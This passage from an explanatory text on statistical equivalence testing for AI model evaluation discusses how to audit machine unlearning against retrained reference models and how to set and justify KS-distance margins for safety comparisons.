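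Models can fail a test of exact equality for harmless reasons, so requiring equality is not a good way to avoid choosing a margin. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, tried several ways of making an image classifier forget ten images and compared each result with a model retrained from scratch without them. They also compared two models retrained this way, one of which used a different batch size (the number of images per training step) or half as many steps. Neither had been trained on the ten images, but three of the four tests rejected equality every time. The one test that could allow a small tolerance still rejected every time for the model with half as many steps and 40% of the time for the one with a different batch size.

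The alternative test uses three samples, one each from the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained model. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. Both retrained variants passed every time, and training on random labels also passed. Fine-tuning on the remaining data failed every time, as did two methods that alter selected weights.

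But a pass is again only a failure to reject, because "unlearning worked" is the null hypothesis. To get positive evidence, an evaluator would have to make "closer to the original" the null and reject it. Even then, relative closeness can be a weak result. In a safety version, the third model could be a copy deliberately trained to be harmful. If that copy were at a KS distance of 0.40 from the reference, a fine-tuned model 0.15 from the reference and 0.25 from the harmful copy would pass despite having changed a good deal.

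Ribero and colleagues think a better question is whether the unlearned model matches any of the models that proper retraining could have produced, but they call a practical test of this an open problem. A simpler approach is to compare the model with several reference runs. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that recognise people and vehicles in images. They train several models by the same procedure without the deleted images, then rank the audited model among them by how badly it does on each deleted image. If it behaves like these models, its average rank should be near the middle.

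To test the method, Chen and colleagues secretly kept some of the identities they were supposed to delete. The average rank showed a difference only when they kept 5%. It missed the difference when they kept 2% (14 of 676 identities), but ranking the identities individually put all 14 in the top 15. As with rare harmful outputs, averaging diluted a change that affected only a few cases.

A safety evaluator could fine-tune the reference model several times on harmless data, with different random seeds, and measure the KS distances between the resulting models. A margin well below those distances would reject models that differ only by ordinary variation. But some ordinary variation may be unacceptable. If the harm rate varied from 0.1% to 1% between runs, a margin wide enough to include them all would permit a tenfold increase.

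Liu and Gandy propose setting the margin from the test's power, as the smallest one that could be certified from the available data with, say, 80% probability if the distributions were equal. This sets the margin by how much data the evaluator has, without considering how large a change would matter. For the DKW bound, the margin is 0.14 with 1,000 outputs per model and 0.45 with 100, so an evaluator who collected less data would get a more lenient standard.

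Setting the margin from the result is worse. Singh once used each audited claim's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five. Singh later withdrew that analysis because a measured difference isn't a standard set in advance, and the count went back to one.

The best starting point is the harm that a change would cause. Suppose a company's model answers a million prompts a day, and the company decides it can't accept 500 harmful answers a day. That is a rate of 0.05%, and showing that the rate is lower takes about 6,000 representative prompts with no harmful answers. People at the company can defend or revise the figure of 500 without knowing statistics.

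### Objections to equivalence tests

Critics can reasonably object that any margin is arbitrary. No natural boundary separates a KS distance of 0.049 from one of 0.051, and a company has an interest in choosing a generous margin. But a non-significant KS test has an implicit margin too. With 1,000 outputs per model, the test guarantees 80% power only for distances of about 0.08 or more. Anyone who accepts its result as "no important change" has in effect accepted a margin of around 0.08, set by the number of outputs the evaluation budget allowed. A regulator can at least challenge a margin that is stated explicitly.

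Publishing the confidence bound as well makes the conclusion depend less on the evaluator's choice of margin, because the bound is valid whatever that margin is. If the bound is 0.114, a reader who would tolerate 0.15 can accept the claim, and one who would tolerate only 0.05 can reject it.

A more serious objection is the number of outputs required. An evaluator needs several thousand from each model to certify a KS distance below 0.05, and needs that many in every group to certify it for each of ten groups of prompts. Testing only the pooled scores would require fewer outputs, but with enough of them the evaluator would certify the two models in the weapons and self-harm example as equivalent.

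Pairing can considerably reduce the number of outputs needed to compare averages and rates, as Singh's table shows. Evaluators can also collect most of their data from the groups where a change would do the most damage. If they still can't collect enough, Singh recommends either widening the margin and saying so, or reporting the difference with its interval without calling the models equivalent. An evaluator with 100 outputs per model and a D of 0.10 could report a 95% upper bound of 0.27 on the KS distance, using the Hoeffding version for independent samples.
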